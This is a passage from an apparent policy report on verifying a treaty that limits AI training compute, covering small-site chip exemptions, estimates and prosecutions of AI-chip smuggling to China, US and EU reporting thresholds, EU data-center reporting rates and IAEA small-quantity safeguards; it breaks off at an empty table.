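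The finished model was weak. After further training for conversation, it could explain why the sky is blue, but it described a security flaw in Google's web browser as an issue that scholars had debated for centuries. Iyer then fine-tuned it on a dictionary of 622 code numbers that security experts use for hacking techniques. After about 15 minutes of training, it correctly named roughly 82 percent of the techniques in its training data, and more training raised this to up to 99.5 percent. It correctly named none of the 50 that Iyer had held back from training, and its answers to general questions got worse.

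These results are reassuring about small models trained from scratch on a machine that fits on a desk, but much less so about fine-tuning in general, because a strong open model already contains the knowledge that this small model lacked.

The university also uses the machines in two undergraduate courses, one on AI and one that prepares students for a security certificate. An inspection rule that covered them would burden teaching and reduce the risk very little. But the draft's memory limit could cover a slightly larger set of the same machines. If the limit includes memory that the AI chip shares with the main processor, ten DGX Sparks in one building would reach 1,280 gigabytes, and an eleventh would exceed the limit. At the pace of the Grambling experiment, the eleven together would do about as much work as one H100 at half its peak 16-bit speed. The draft could avoid this by applying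 the memory limit only to clusters above some minimum speed, such as four H100-equivalents.

### Chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022, US companies have needed a license to export advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling in violation of this rule is the best available evidence of how much AI hardware can go missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, measured by 8-bit speed, were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. An inspectorate that relied on official sales records to check a Chinese declaration would miss all of these chips.

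Epoch approached the number from two directions. The first estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China. It discounts these allegations because some may be false and some chips may not have reached China, and then scales up for cases that nobody discovered. This gives about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles, and gives about 700,000. Epoch blends the two and gives more weight to the first, which has more cases with exact quantities. (The combined figure covers only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies may generally rent computing power abroad under current US rules.)

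The sales evidence suggests a market of many modest transactions. Epoch AI cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that counted more than 70 distributors, many of which had dozens of chips. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If 70 sellers each sold 50 chips a month, they would sell 42,000 a year. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and likely unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

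The known diversions outside China look very different. Sorting Epoch AI's twelve cases by size gives the following totals.

| Size of case (H100-equivalents) | Cases | Total H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 2 | 252,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 | 28,000 | 10% |
| Less than 1,000 | 3 | 147 | 0.05% |

Two intermediaries account for nine-tenths of the total. One bought servers from the manufacturer Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Its data centers reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported, though this does not prove that the missing chips went to China. A buyer in China may order 200 chips from a dealer who took them from a shipment of thousands, so small sales do not show that smugglers collected the chips in small lots. Epoch is unsure how much of the dealers' supply comes from large operations.

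### Three prosecutions

The smallest of the three cases here involved Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the company never sold any real estate, and four people used it to buy Nvidia chips from an electronics company in Alabama. They allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors did not disclose what first led them to the company. By Epoch's measure, the 400 A100s are equivalent to 126 H100s. If each A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the draft treaty's memory limit would allow 16 per exempt site, so a violator would need 25 such sites to hold all 400.

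In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in Texas to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s within eight months, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* adds that the company had been inactive for about ten years before it placed these orders with a single supplier in North Carolina, and that it paid $53 million. Epoch counts 1,776 chips that reached China, which means the company paid about $30,000 per chip, close to the normal price.

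Hao Global was one part of a larger investigation in which the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips. Other buyers in the investigation allegedly named American customers while ordering chips for someone else. The authorities detained some of these goods, but the Justice Department did not explain what first made them suspicious. A seller could have noticed at least one warning sign in Hao Global's orders, since few companies go from no business to buying well over a thousand AI chips.

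The third case is far larger. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the two employees remain allegations.

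In this case, the size of the orders raised suspicion. As they grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff stopped some shipments and started audits, Nonpro Archive reports. Prosecutors say the buyer did not have enough data-center space to use or store what it bought. But the audits did not stop the scheme. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025, and used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Chip inspectors who only count boxes and read labels can be wrong about thousands of servers, so they need to switch on a random sample and read each chip's identity electronically.

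### Small lots and undetected cases

The record clearly shows that chips can be diverted on a scale that matters. Even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 290 times the thousand H100s that could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The evidence that small lots add up to such amounts is weaker. The three smallest known cases total 147 H100-equivalents, and a threshold of 16 per site would not have exempted the two intermediaries that account for most of the chips in the table. They would have had to declare their chips, and inspectors would then have had to discover that the chips were gone.

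Small cases may be rare in the record because they are hard to discover. In the Supermicro case, growing orders prompted the audits. Epoch AI cites a broker's $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. An order for eight chips triggers neither an audit nor a visit, and a license exemption for small orders would remove one more check. Prosecutors and journalists also have limited time and tend to spend it on the largest cases.

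Nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of diverted computing power, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. The rate is also an average over all chips, so if investigators find most large diversions and almost no small ones, small diversions could be a much greater share of the true total than of the known cases.

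Smuggling also tends to be discovered late. In October 2026 the police arrested the owner of a small California computer company for allegedly smuggling $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. In a Georgia case that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, prosecutors say the conspiracy began in May 2023, almost three years before they announced charges. Investigators may have known about these schemes well before the public did, but even a one-year delay gives a thousand diverted H100s enough time to complete about a dozen banned runs.

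Smuggling might be harder under an international agreement than it is today. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them, and the Chinese government has no reason to stop imports it wants. If China joined an agreement, it would be obliged to close this market, which would hinder private smugglers as long as the government itself complied. But sellers would then hide their remaining sales, and outside researchers would lose the listings and interviews that half of Epoch's method depends on.

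Lawful buyers can also pass chips on. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Sellers would therefore have to report second-hand sales and small orders too, with each chip's serial number and new owner. The inspectorate could then add up the purchases of related buyers, even if each buyer stayed below the site threshold.

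## Size thresholds in US and EU rules

Governments have already written size thresholds for AI clusters, chip orders and data centers, but for purposes other than verifying a limit on AI. In 2024 the United States proposed requiring owners to report very large clusters, and in 2025 it planned to let foreign buyers import modest numbers of chips without a license. The European Union requires data centers above a certain power to report every year. Only the EU rule took full effect, so it is the only one that shows how many owners report when the law requires it.

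### The US proposal to report large clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information on the largest AI models and computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) the following September. Owners would have to report any cluster that had a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and whose machines were connected, directly or through other machines, by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Anyone who carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would also have to report it.

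The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or 6,300 times the draft treaty's limit of 16. But the proposal does not specify 16-bit operations. If BIS counted 8-bit operations, about 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold, so an owner with 70,000 could not tell from the text whether to report them.

The proposal's cluster threshold would cover owners who could complete a reportable run within a month. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, a cluster at the threshold, with 101,000 H100s, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A developer who used a smaller cluster for longer would still have to report the run. The same cluster threshold would be useless for the draft treaty, because a cluster just below it could finish a banned run in seven hours. In the invented country, the largest sites have 40,000 H100-equivalents each, so no owner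 would have to report a cluster.

BIS chose such a high threshold because it only wanted to know which US companies could build the most powerful models, and whether those models would be reliable and secure enough for military suppliers. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the aim as assessing defense-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research. A handful of reports would be enough for that. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms, and it had already sent a mandatory survey to the developers it knew of in January 2024. An inspectorate would have the much harder task of establishing that nobody outside the known companies has enough chips for a violation.

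Reporting would have taken the companies about 5,000 hours a year in total, according to the Federal Register, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. Much of that time would have gone to answering questions about models, such as how the developer protects them from theft and what its safety tests found. Listing chips and addresses would take much less time.

The proposal's reporting schedule would be useful in a chip agreement. Companies would notify BIS every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. If an owner who split 30 H100s between two rooms had to keep filing for almost two years, inspectors would have time to ask where the chips went. This works only for clusters that were already on the list.

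BIS also planned to update the thresholds as technology advanced, which might keep the number of reporting companies small. Such updates make sense for a rule about whichever companies are in the lead, but they would weaken a ban on training above a fixed amount, for the same reason that indexing the 16-H100 limit to chip prices would.

The proposal never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policies, listed it as unfinished in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. However, the legal power to demand reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies and inspect their premises to assess whether industry can support national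 defense. Revoking the order did not repeal that law, so a future US government might not need an entirely new law to start counting large clusters.

### Exemptions for small chip orders

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on AI diffusion, the spread of advanced chips and models to other countries. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, countries such as China and Russia remained barred from buying them, and every other country got a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

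According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), orders of up to 1,700 advanced chips did not need a license, and most orders were within this limit. These orders may still have been a minority of the chips sold, since a few cloud companies buy far more than everyone else. For H100s, 1,700 chips come to 26.9 million TPP. The limit applied to each recipient's total for a calendar year, not to each order.

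The limit was low for the rule's purpose. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025) summarized a leaked draft of the rule, which shows that officials were mainly worried about models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need almost five years for such a run, but only 17 days for the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft treaty bans.

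A yearly limit on purchases does not limit how many chips a buyer can accumulate. Suppose a buyer orders 1,700 H100s every January and keeps them all running. It has 3,400 in the second year and 5,100 in the third, and reaches a total of 10²⁶ operations after about two years and seven months. An inspectorate should therefore set its threshold by the number of chips an owner holds, and use purchase records only to check that number.

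The exemption also undermined the country quotas. BIS planned to track each country's use of its quota, but small orders did not count toward it. Thirty recipients that each bought the maximum in one year would import 807 million TPP, slightly more than the whole quota, without using any of it. An aggregate cap in a chip agreement would fail in the same way if it left out small sites.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, shortly before most of its requirements were due to take effect. In March 2026 the press reported on a draft replacement. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes three levels of review based on the size of the purchase.

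| Size of purchase | Reported treatment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips | Lighter review, probably a license exemption with conditions |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Government approval before the buyer can apply for a license, with disclosure of the data center's purpose and customers |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the buyer's government and investment in US AI |

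The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so 1,000 of them are equivalent to about 2,500 H100s. The new limit was lower than the old one in number of chips but higher in computing power.

Fudan expects that even the smallest buyers would have had to show a business record from before October 2022, explain where their money came from and disclose who ultimately owned them. They might also have had to accept chips that report their location, a feature that two bills in Congress would require. Fudan infers these conditions from existing US guidance and pending legislation, so the actual rule might have been milder. Still, a chip agreement could usefully take the same approach, exempting small buyers from approval while requiring them to identify themselves.

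Buyers in the middle group might have had to let US officials into their data centers to inspect the servers and read the operating logs. Fudan sees this as a challenge to the host country's sovereignty and data security. An international inspectorate might meet less resistance because it would also inspect American sites, but companies would have the same worries about their customers' data.

The government withdrew this draft on March 13, 2026, after chipmakers' shares fell and officials disagreed about it. Licensing foreign data centers with more than about 758 H100s is still a plan, so neither the 1,700-chip allowance nor the lighter treatment below 1,000 chips is in force.

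### How buyers split orders

Any limit on the size of an order gives buyers a reason to split their purchases. Someone who wants 5,000 chips under a limit of 1,700 per order can place three orders. A limit on the total for each recipient prevents this, but the buyer can set up more companies. The table shows how many chips one owner could buy without a license under four versions of the limit. The owner in this example controls five companies, and each places four orders a year for as many chips as the rule allows.

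| The limit of 1,700 applies to | Chips after one year | Chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Each order | 34,000 | 102,000 |
| Each recipient's purchases in a year | 8,500 | 25,500 |
| Each owner's purchases in a year, with all affiliates | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| Each owner's total holdings, with all affiliates | 1,700 | 1,700 |

A rule on affiliates treats companies under common control as one buyer, so it has to define control. If the rule defines control as owning more than half of a company, for example, an owner could avoid it by holding 49 percent of each company and leaving the rest to a friendly partner. Asking how the companies are funded can help detect this, because five supposedly independent companies may all be spending money from the same account.

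The business-record condition is meant to exclude shell companies created for a single purchase. It would stop a smuggler who registers a new firm, but not one who buys an old firm with a plausible history. Checking the registration date alone would not have stopped Hao Global, the long-inactive Texas company that smuggled H100s. The condition would also exclude honest companies founded since 2022, which include many AI startups.

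To enforce a yearly limit, someone has to add up each buyer's orders from all sellers. A seller knows only its own sales, so a buyer with five suppliers could buy the maximum from each. The buyer could sign a statement about its total purchases, but a smuggler would lie. Having every seller report to one office would solve this, but the reports would have to include sales that need no license.

Affiliate rules are also much weaker against governments than against smugglers, because a state runs its own company register and can make five ministries or universities look independent of each other. Foreign inspectors would do better to compare total chip sales to the country with the total its chip owners declare, which doesn't require working out who controls whom.

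### The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold

Since 2024, the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report on their energy use. This figure covers computers and related equipment but not cooling. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 specifies what the data centers must report. The European Commission uses the reports for planning and to assess how efficiently data centers use energy and water.

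Nvidia specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its own server with eight H100s. A site with 500 kilowatts could power 49 of these servers, or 392 chips. If network switches, storage and other equipment add a tenth to the power per server, the site could run only 44 servers, or 352 chips. The 500-kilowatt threshold therefore corresponds to roughly 350 to 390 H100s at a site used only for AI.

Newer chips provide more computing for the same power. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server needs up to 14.3 kilowatts and provides about 18 H100-equivalents, so 34 of these servers fit within 500 kilowatts and together provide about 610 H100-equivalents.

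The next table compares the thresholds in this section with the draft treaty's. The last column shows how long a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a site or buyer exactly at the threshold, at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed.

| Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting, proposed 2024 | 101,000 | 7 hours |
| Lighter US export review, draft of March 2026 | 2,500 | 12 days |
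| US export exemption, January 2025 | 1,700 | 17 days |
| US licensing of foreign data centers, planned | 758 | 39 days |
| EU reporting, 500 kW | 350–390 | 11–12 weeks |
| German reporting, 300 kW | 210–230 | 4–5 months |
| Draft treaty | 16 | 5 years |

In the invented country, the EU threshold would have the same effect as a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents. It would exempt the 7,000 sites with 30 or fewer and cover the 200 sites with 600 each, assuming that these sites run only AI servers. The EU reports are thus the best available evidence of how mid-sized sites respond when they must declare themselves, although many of the sites that file them have no AI chips.

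The reports would not help an inspector count chips, because owners fill in 24 indicators, including water use, waste heat and types of refrigerant, but not the number of AI chips. Reports for a site with 300 H100s and a site full of mail servers could be nearly identical. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, whatever their size. This exemption is harmless in a survey of energy efficiency, but under a chip agreement a government could put a secret training project in such a building.

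### How many sites reported

The first reporting deadline was September 15, 2024. Nine months later, 770 data centers had reported, according to *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by consultants for the European Commission. That was about 35 percent of the 2,199 data centers they estimated were in the EU. The share varied widely between countries.

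| Country | Estimated data centers | Data centers that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |
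| **All 27 EU countries** | **2,199** | **770** | **35%** |

(Estonia did send figures for three data centers, but only as ranges, and the consultants left them out.)

The 35 percent figure is based on all 2,199 data centers, including sites below 500 kilowatts, which mostly have no duty to report, so it does not show what share of obliged owners complied. Only 608 of the 770 reports came from sites above that size. If all 2,199 data centers were above the threshold, 28 percent of those obliged would have reported. If only half were, the share would be 55 percent. The consultants found no source on how many data centers are above 500 kilowatts and concluded that they could not measure the scheme's success more accurately.

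The estimate of 2,199 is doubtful. It relies largely on Data Center Map, where owners list their sites voluntarily, and no EU country could provide a full count of the data centers on its territory. By August 2026 the same database listed almost 2,800 in the EU, with a total capacity of 50.5 gigawatts, according to Eunews (2026). The Greek magazine InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) gives a capacity of only 12 gigawatts for 2025. Part of the gap may come from planned sites, which Data Center Map also lists. But an inspectorate could not use capacity estimates that differ by a factor of four to tell whether a few hundred sites are missing.

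Germany has the highest share of reports and a lower threshold, since its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centers to report from 300 kilowatts. The lower threshold alone does not explain the higher share, because 262 of the 335 German reports came from sites above 500 kilowatts. Germany also had its own national law, while Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect the data. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* tells owners to report to the European database even though Ireland is still writing the directive into national law. The comparison suggests that a national authority with its own legal powers increases reporting, but the countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

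Some owners reported without having to. Of the 101 reports from sites between 100 and 500 kilowatts, 57 came from Germany, where some were obligatory. The other 44 came from countries such as France and the Netherlands, where owners may have misread the rule or reported to be on the safe side. A threshold does not stop every small owner from reporting, so the inspectorate needs a way to handle the extra reports.

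### Why owners did not report

The consultants found that reports were missing because the scheme was new, many owners and some national authorities were late, and uploading data for several sites at once often failed. Deliberate concealment was not among the reasons they found. They contacted authorities and industry associations in countries with few or no reports and received one reply.

Colocation centers filed 54 percent of the reports and had a more lasting problem. Their operators often do not know what their customers' servers are doing, and contracts may forbid them to share what they do know. In a chip agreement, an operator could report the power and floor space of each room, but the company that owns the servers would have to declare the chips. Inspectors could compare the two declarations and ask about any mismatch, such as a tenant reporting eight chips in a room that the operator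 supplies with 100 kilowatts.

Many of the reports were also incomplete. Of the 85 Dutch data centers, 31 do not appear in any of the study's size categories, mainly because they left out their installed power. Installed power determines whether a site has to report, so the authorities could not tell which of these sites were above the threshold.

Other figures must be wrong. Sites reported an average of 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough to use about 150 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load. But they reported that their IT equipment used an average of only 15.5 million, a tenth of that. For the median site, which a few extreme values do not affect, the share is a plausible 48 percent. Some owners probably entered their power in the wrong unit. An inspectorate could catch such mistakes without visiting the site if its form asked for two figures that can be checked against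 each other, such as the number of chips and the power of the servers that contain them.

Later rounds did not solve these problems. According to the Uptime Institute (2025), a data-center advisory company, the number of data centers that reported in the Netherlands in the second round was again well below three separate estimates of the total, which ranged from 184 to 289. Sites with almost half of the reported floor space did not state their energy use. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) adds that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round across the EU. Owners with nothing illegal to hide may still not want competitors to know their capacity or costs.

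The Commission is now trying to make the reports more useful to owners. Under rules it announced in September 2026, each reporting data center would get a public label grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The 500-kilowatt threshold stays, but smaller sites can join voluntarily. InfoCom reports that the rest of each site's data would remain confidential and that national authorities would get time to check the reports before the first labels come out in August 2027. A good grade could attract customers, so efficient sites would benefit from reporting. A chip agreement could offer a similar advantage by letting only declared owners buy new chips or have old ones repaired.

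### What this means for chip declarations

If most owners ignore or overlook a reporting duty at first, an undeclared site is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose the invented country required all 7,220 sites to declare their chips and 35 percent did so in the first round. About 4,700 sites would be missing. If 25 of these belonged to a violator, the inspectorate would have to find them among thousands of hospitals and laboratories that had overlooked or ignored the requirement. If following up on each missing site took half a day of letters and phone calls, the inspectorate would need about 2,350 working days, compared with 900 to check the forms of every site in the country.

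The initial response rate could be even lower than in the EU. A 500-kilowatt data center usually has professional managers, and often lawyers who follow new regulations, but a single AI server may belong to a research group whose members have never heard of the agreement. The Uptime Institute found a hint of this in the first Dutch reporting round, when only three of the 80 reported facilities were enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use. Most of the others belonged to businesses that rent out space or computing and regularly deal with regulators.

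There are also reasons to expect a better response. A chip declaration could fit on one page, whereas the EU form asks for measurements that some sites had never taken. Governments would probably enforce an agreement about dangerous AI more strictly than a survey of energy efficiency. Most importantly, an inspectorate could use manufacturers' sales records, rather than a voluntary database, to find out who should have reported. It could then write to every known buyer that had not filed a declaration, which would shorten the list of missing owners considerably.

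Late declarations and corrections should therefore carry no penalty for at least one full round, and the inspectorate should treat a missing form as suspicious only after contacting the owner. Violators would get this grace period too, but inspectors could limit the damage by starting with the largest buyers in the sales records. A buyer of 400 undeclared chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks, while the owner of one eight-chip server would need ten years.

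## Nuclear safeguards: exemptions for small quantities

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These agreements set out safeguards, which are the IAEA's checks on the states' nuclear material. States can have a small amount of material exempted from safeguards, but the main limit applies to the whole country, not to each site.

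### One kilogram per state

A state can ask the IAEA to exempt material based on its use, such as gram quantities in instrument sensors or material that goes into non-nuclear products like alloys and ceramics. It can also ask to exempt small quantities whatever their use, as long as the total exempted this way never exceeds one kilogram of "special fissionable material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium.

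The one-kilogram limit applies to a weighted sum, much as a limit in H100-equivalents does for chips. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment, which is the share of the uranium made up of isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment. Below 20 percent, it counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. A state could therefore use the whole exemption on 1 kilogram of plutonium, 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 80 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent.

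The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so a state that used its whole exemption for plutonium would have an eighth of that amount. The limits on less dangerous material are looser. A state can exempt ten metric tons of natural uranium, which contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, more than a bomb needs. To make a bomb from it, the state would have to enrich the uranium or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor, and it must declare enrichment plants and reactors of any size. An exempt H100, by contrast, can be used for training without any such intermediate step.

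A limit per site could exempt much more material. Suppose a country had 20 laboratories with 900 grams of plutonium each. If every site below one kilogram were exempt, all 20 laboratories would qualify, with a total of 18 kilograms, enough for two bombs. Under the actual rule, the state could exempt one of the laboratories and 100 grams at another. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s has no aggregate cap, so it works like the per-site limit.

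A nuclear exemption also leaves a record, because the state has to request it and its accounts then show the exempted material as a reduction in the inventory. In the United States, which accepts safeguards voluntarily, the government submits the request and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notifies the company that holds the material, according to the commission's *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*. The safeguards agreement has to provide for bringing exempt material back under safeguards if someone wants to store or process it together with safeguarded material. A chip agreement could likewise end a server's exemption when its owner connects it to a declared cluster.

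### Small locations that stay on the list

Most small holdings do not need an exemption, because the ordinary duties for them are light. INFCIRC/153 measures holdings in effective kilograms, another weighted unit. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram, and so are 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent. Reactors, enrichment plants and a few other types of plant always count as facilities. Anywhere else, such as a university laboratory, is a facility only if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. Otherwise, it is a "location outside facilities".

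| Type of holding | The limit applies to | Does the IAEA know of it? | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted material, up to 1 kg of special fissionable material | The whole state | Yes, from the state's request | None |
| Location outside facilities, up to 1 effective kg | Each location | Yes | At most one a year |
| Facility with up to 5 effective kg | Each facility | Yes | At most one a year |
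| Larger facility | Each facility | Yes | More, depending on the type of plant and the amount |

For a location outside facilities, the state reports the user's name and address, what the material is for, and how the user keeps track of it. The IAEA can routinely inspect such a location at most once a year. A small chip owner could report roughly the same information on a one-page form.

Small locations get lighter duties, but a state can exempt them from inspection only within the one-kilogram total, so it gains little by splitting its stock. If it spread five kilograms of plutonium evenly over ten laboratories, inspectors might visit each of them less often, but eight of the ten would have to stay under safeguards. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, an owner who splits 150 H100s evenly among ten rooms takes all ten off the list.

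INFCIRC/153 also has a rule against splitting exports. A state must give advance notice if it sends another state more than one effective kilogram, or several smaller shipments that together exceed this amount within three months. It could avoid the notice by spacing the shipments out, but it would still have to report each one in its regular accounts, due within 30 days after the end of the month. The US exemption for orders of up to 1,700 chips needed similar rules.

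### Why the IAEA revised the small quantities protocol

Even light duties burden a country with no reactor and only a few grams of uranium. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed procedures in a country's safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), the protocol was for states that had little or no nuclear material and none in a facility. Its material limits are the same as those for exemptions, including the one-kilogram limit.

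Under the original text, a state did not have to submit a first report of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not carry out inspections there. Inspectors therefore could not check that the state was below the limit. A declaration threshold creates the same difficulty for small chip sites, but the nuclear exemption covered entire countries.

By 2005 the small quantities protocol was in force for 76 states, according to the IAEA. That June the agency's Board of Governors agreed that it was "a weakness of the safeguards system", as the Arms Control Association reported, and in September the Board revised the protocol. Under the revised protocol, states have to report all their nuclear material at the start, accept inspections, and give the IAEA early design information about any nuclear facility they plan. A state that has a facility or has decided to build one no longer qualifies.

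The revision mainly restored the initial declaration and the right to visit. The Board did not lower the limits on material, and a small holder can still avoid most of the routine paperwork and combine several reports into one a year. These choices suggest that the IAEA would accept small quantities only if they were reported. This supports counting all chips before granting any exemption, though the IAEA had far fewer holders to deal with than a chip inspectorate would.

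The revision applied to an existing protocol only after the state agreed to it in an exchange of letters. By June 2025, 86 states had a protocol with the revised text and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Those 13 states still do not have to submit an initial report or give inspectors access. The IAEA no longer draws a yearly safeguards conclusion on whether such states' nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. In June, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged the remaining states to update their protocols or give them up.

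Most of these states may have hardly any nuclear material, but the IAEA cannot confirm that. Some states are still on the list more than twenty years after the Board's decision. Negotiators of a chip agreement could avoid the same delay by making exemptions expire after a year or two unless the inspectorate renews them. States would accept this condition more easily at the start than after thousands of owners had come to rely on the exemption.

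### Saudi Arabia's protocol

The best-known dispute over the original text concerned Saudi Arabia, which kept that text while developing a nuclear energy program (Ahmad, 2024). The kingdom wanted to generate nuclear power and to mine its own uranium for use at home and for export, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia on track to tighten nuclear oversight* (2024). In September 2024 it still qualified for the protocol because it had not started up its first reactor (VOA, 2024).

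Under the original rule, a state lost the exemption only once it had nuclear material in a facility. A government could plan and build a reactor and train its staff while most safeguards procedures remained suspended, as long as it did not load the fuel. Under the revised text, the decision to build would have ended the exemption. Saudi Arabia could keep its old protocol without breaking any rule, so the IAEA could only try to persuade it to give it up.

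Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called on all states with small quantities protocols to amend or rescind them, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. Saudi Arabia announced in 2023 that it would give up its protocol, and in July 2024 it asked the IAEA to rescind it. The change took effect on December 31, 2024, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024). Five other states, including Bolivia and Fiji, adopted the revised protocol text in 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

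Timing would matter even more for chips, because owners can start using a server within days of delivery, while a reactor takes years to build. If owners had to declare only after switching on a site's seventeenth H100, they could collect hundreds of boxed chips first. They should therefore have to declare when they place an order that would take the site over the threshold.

### An aggregate cap for chips

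The one-kilogram limit is the nuclear equivalent of an aggregate cap. To set a similar cap for chips, negotiators would have to decide how much exempt computing power a state could use without being able to complete a banned training run.

At 990 trillion operations per second and 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Dividing a training limit by this number gives the number of H100s needed to reach the limit in a year. Chips at scattered sites work less efficiently, so the last column assumes they achieve 30 percent as much useful training as the same chips in one place.

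| Training limit | Where it applies | H100s needed, no loss | H100s needed, 30% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
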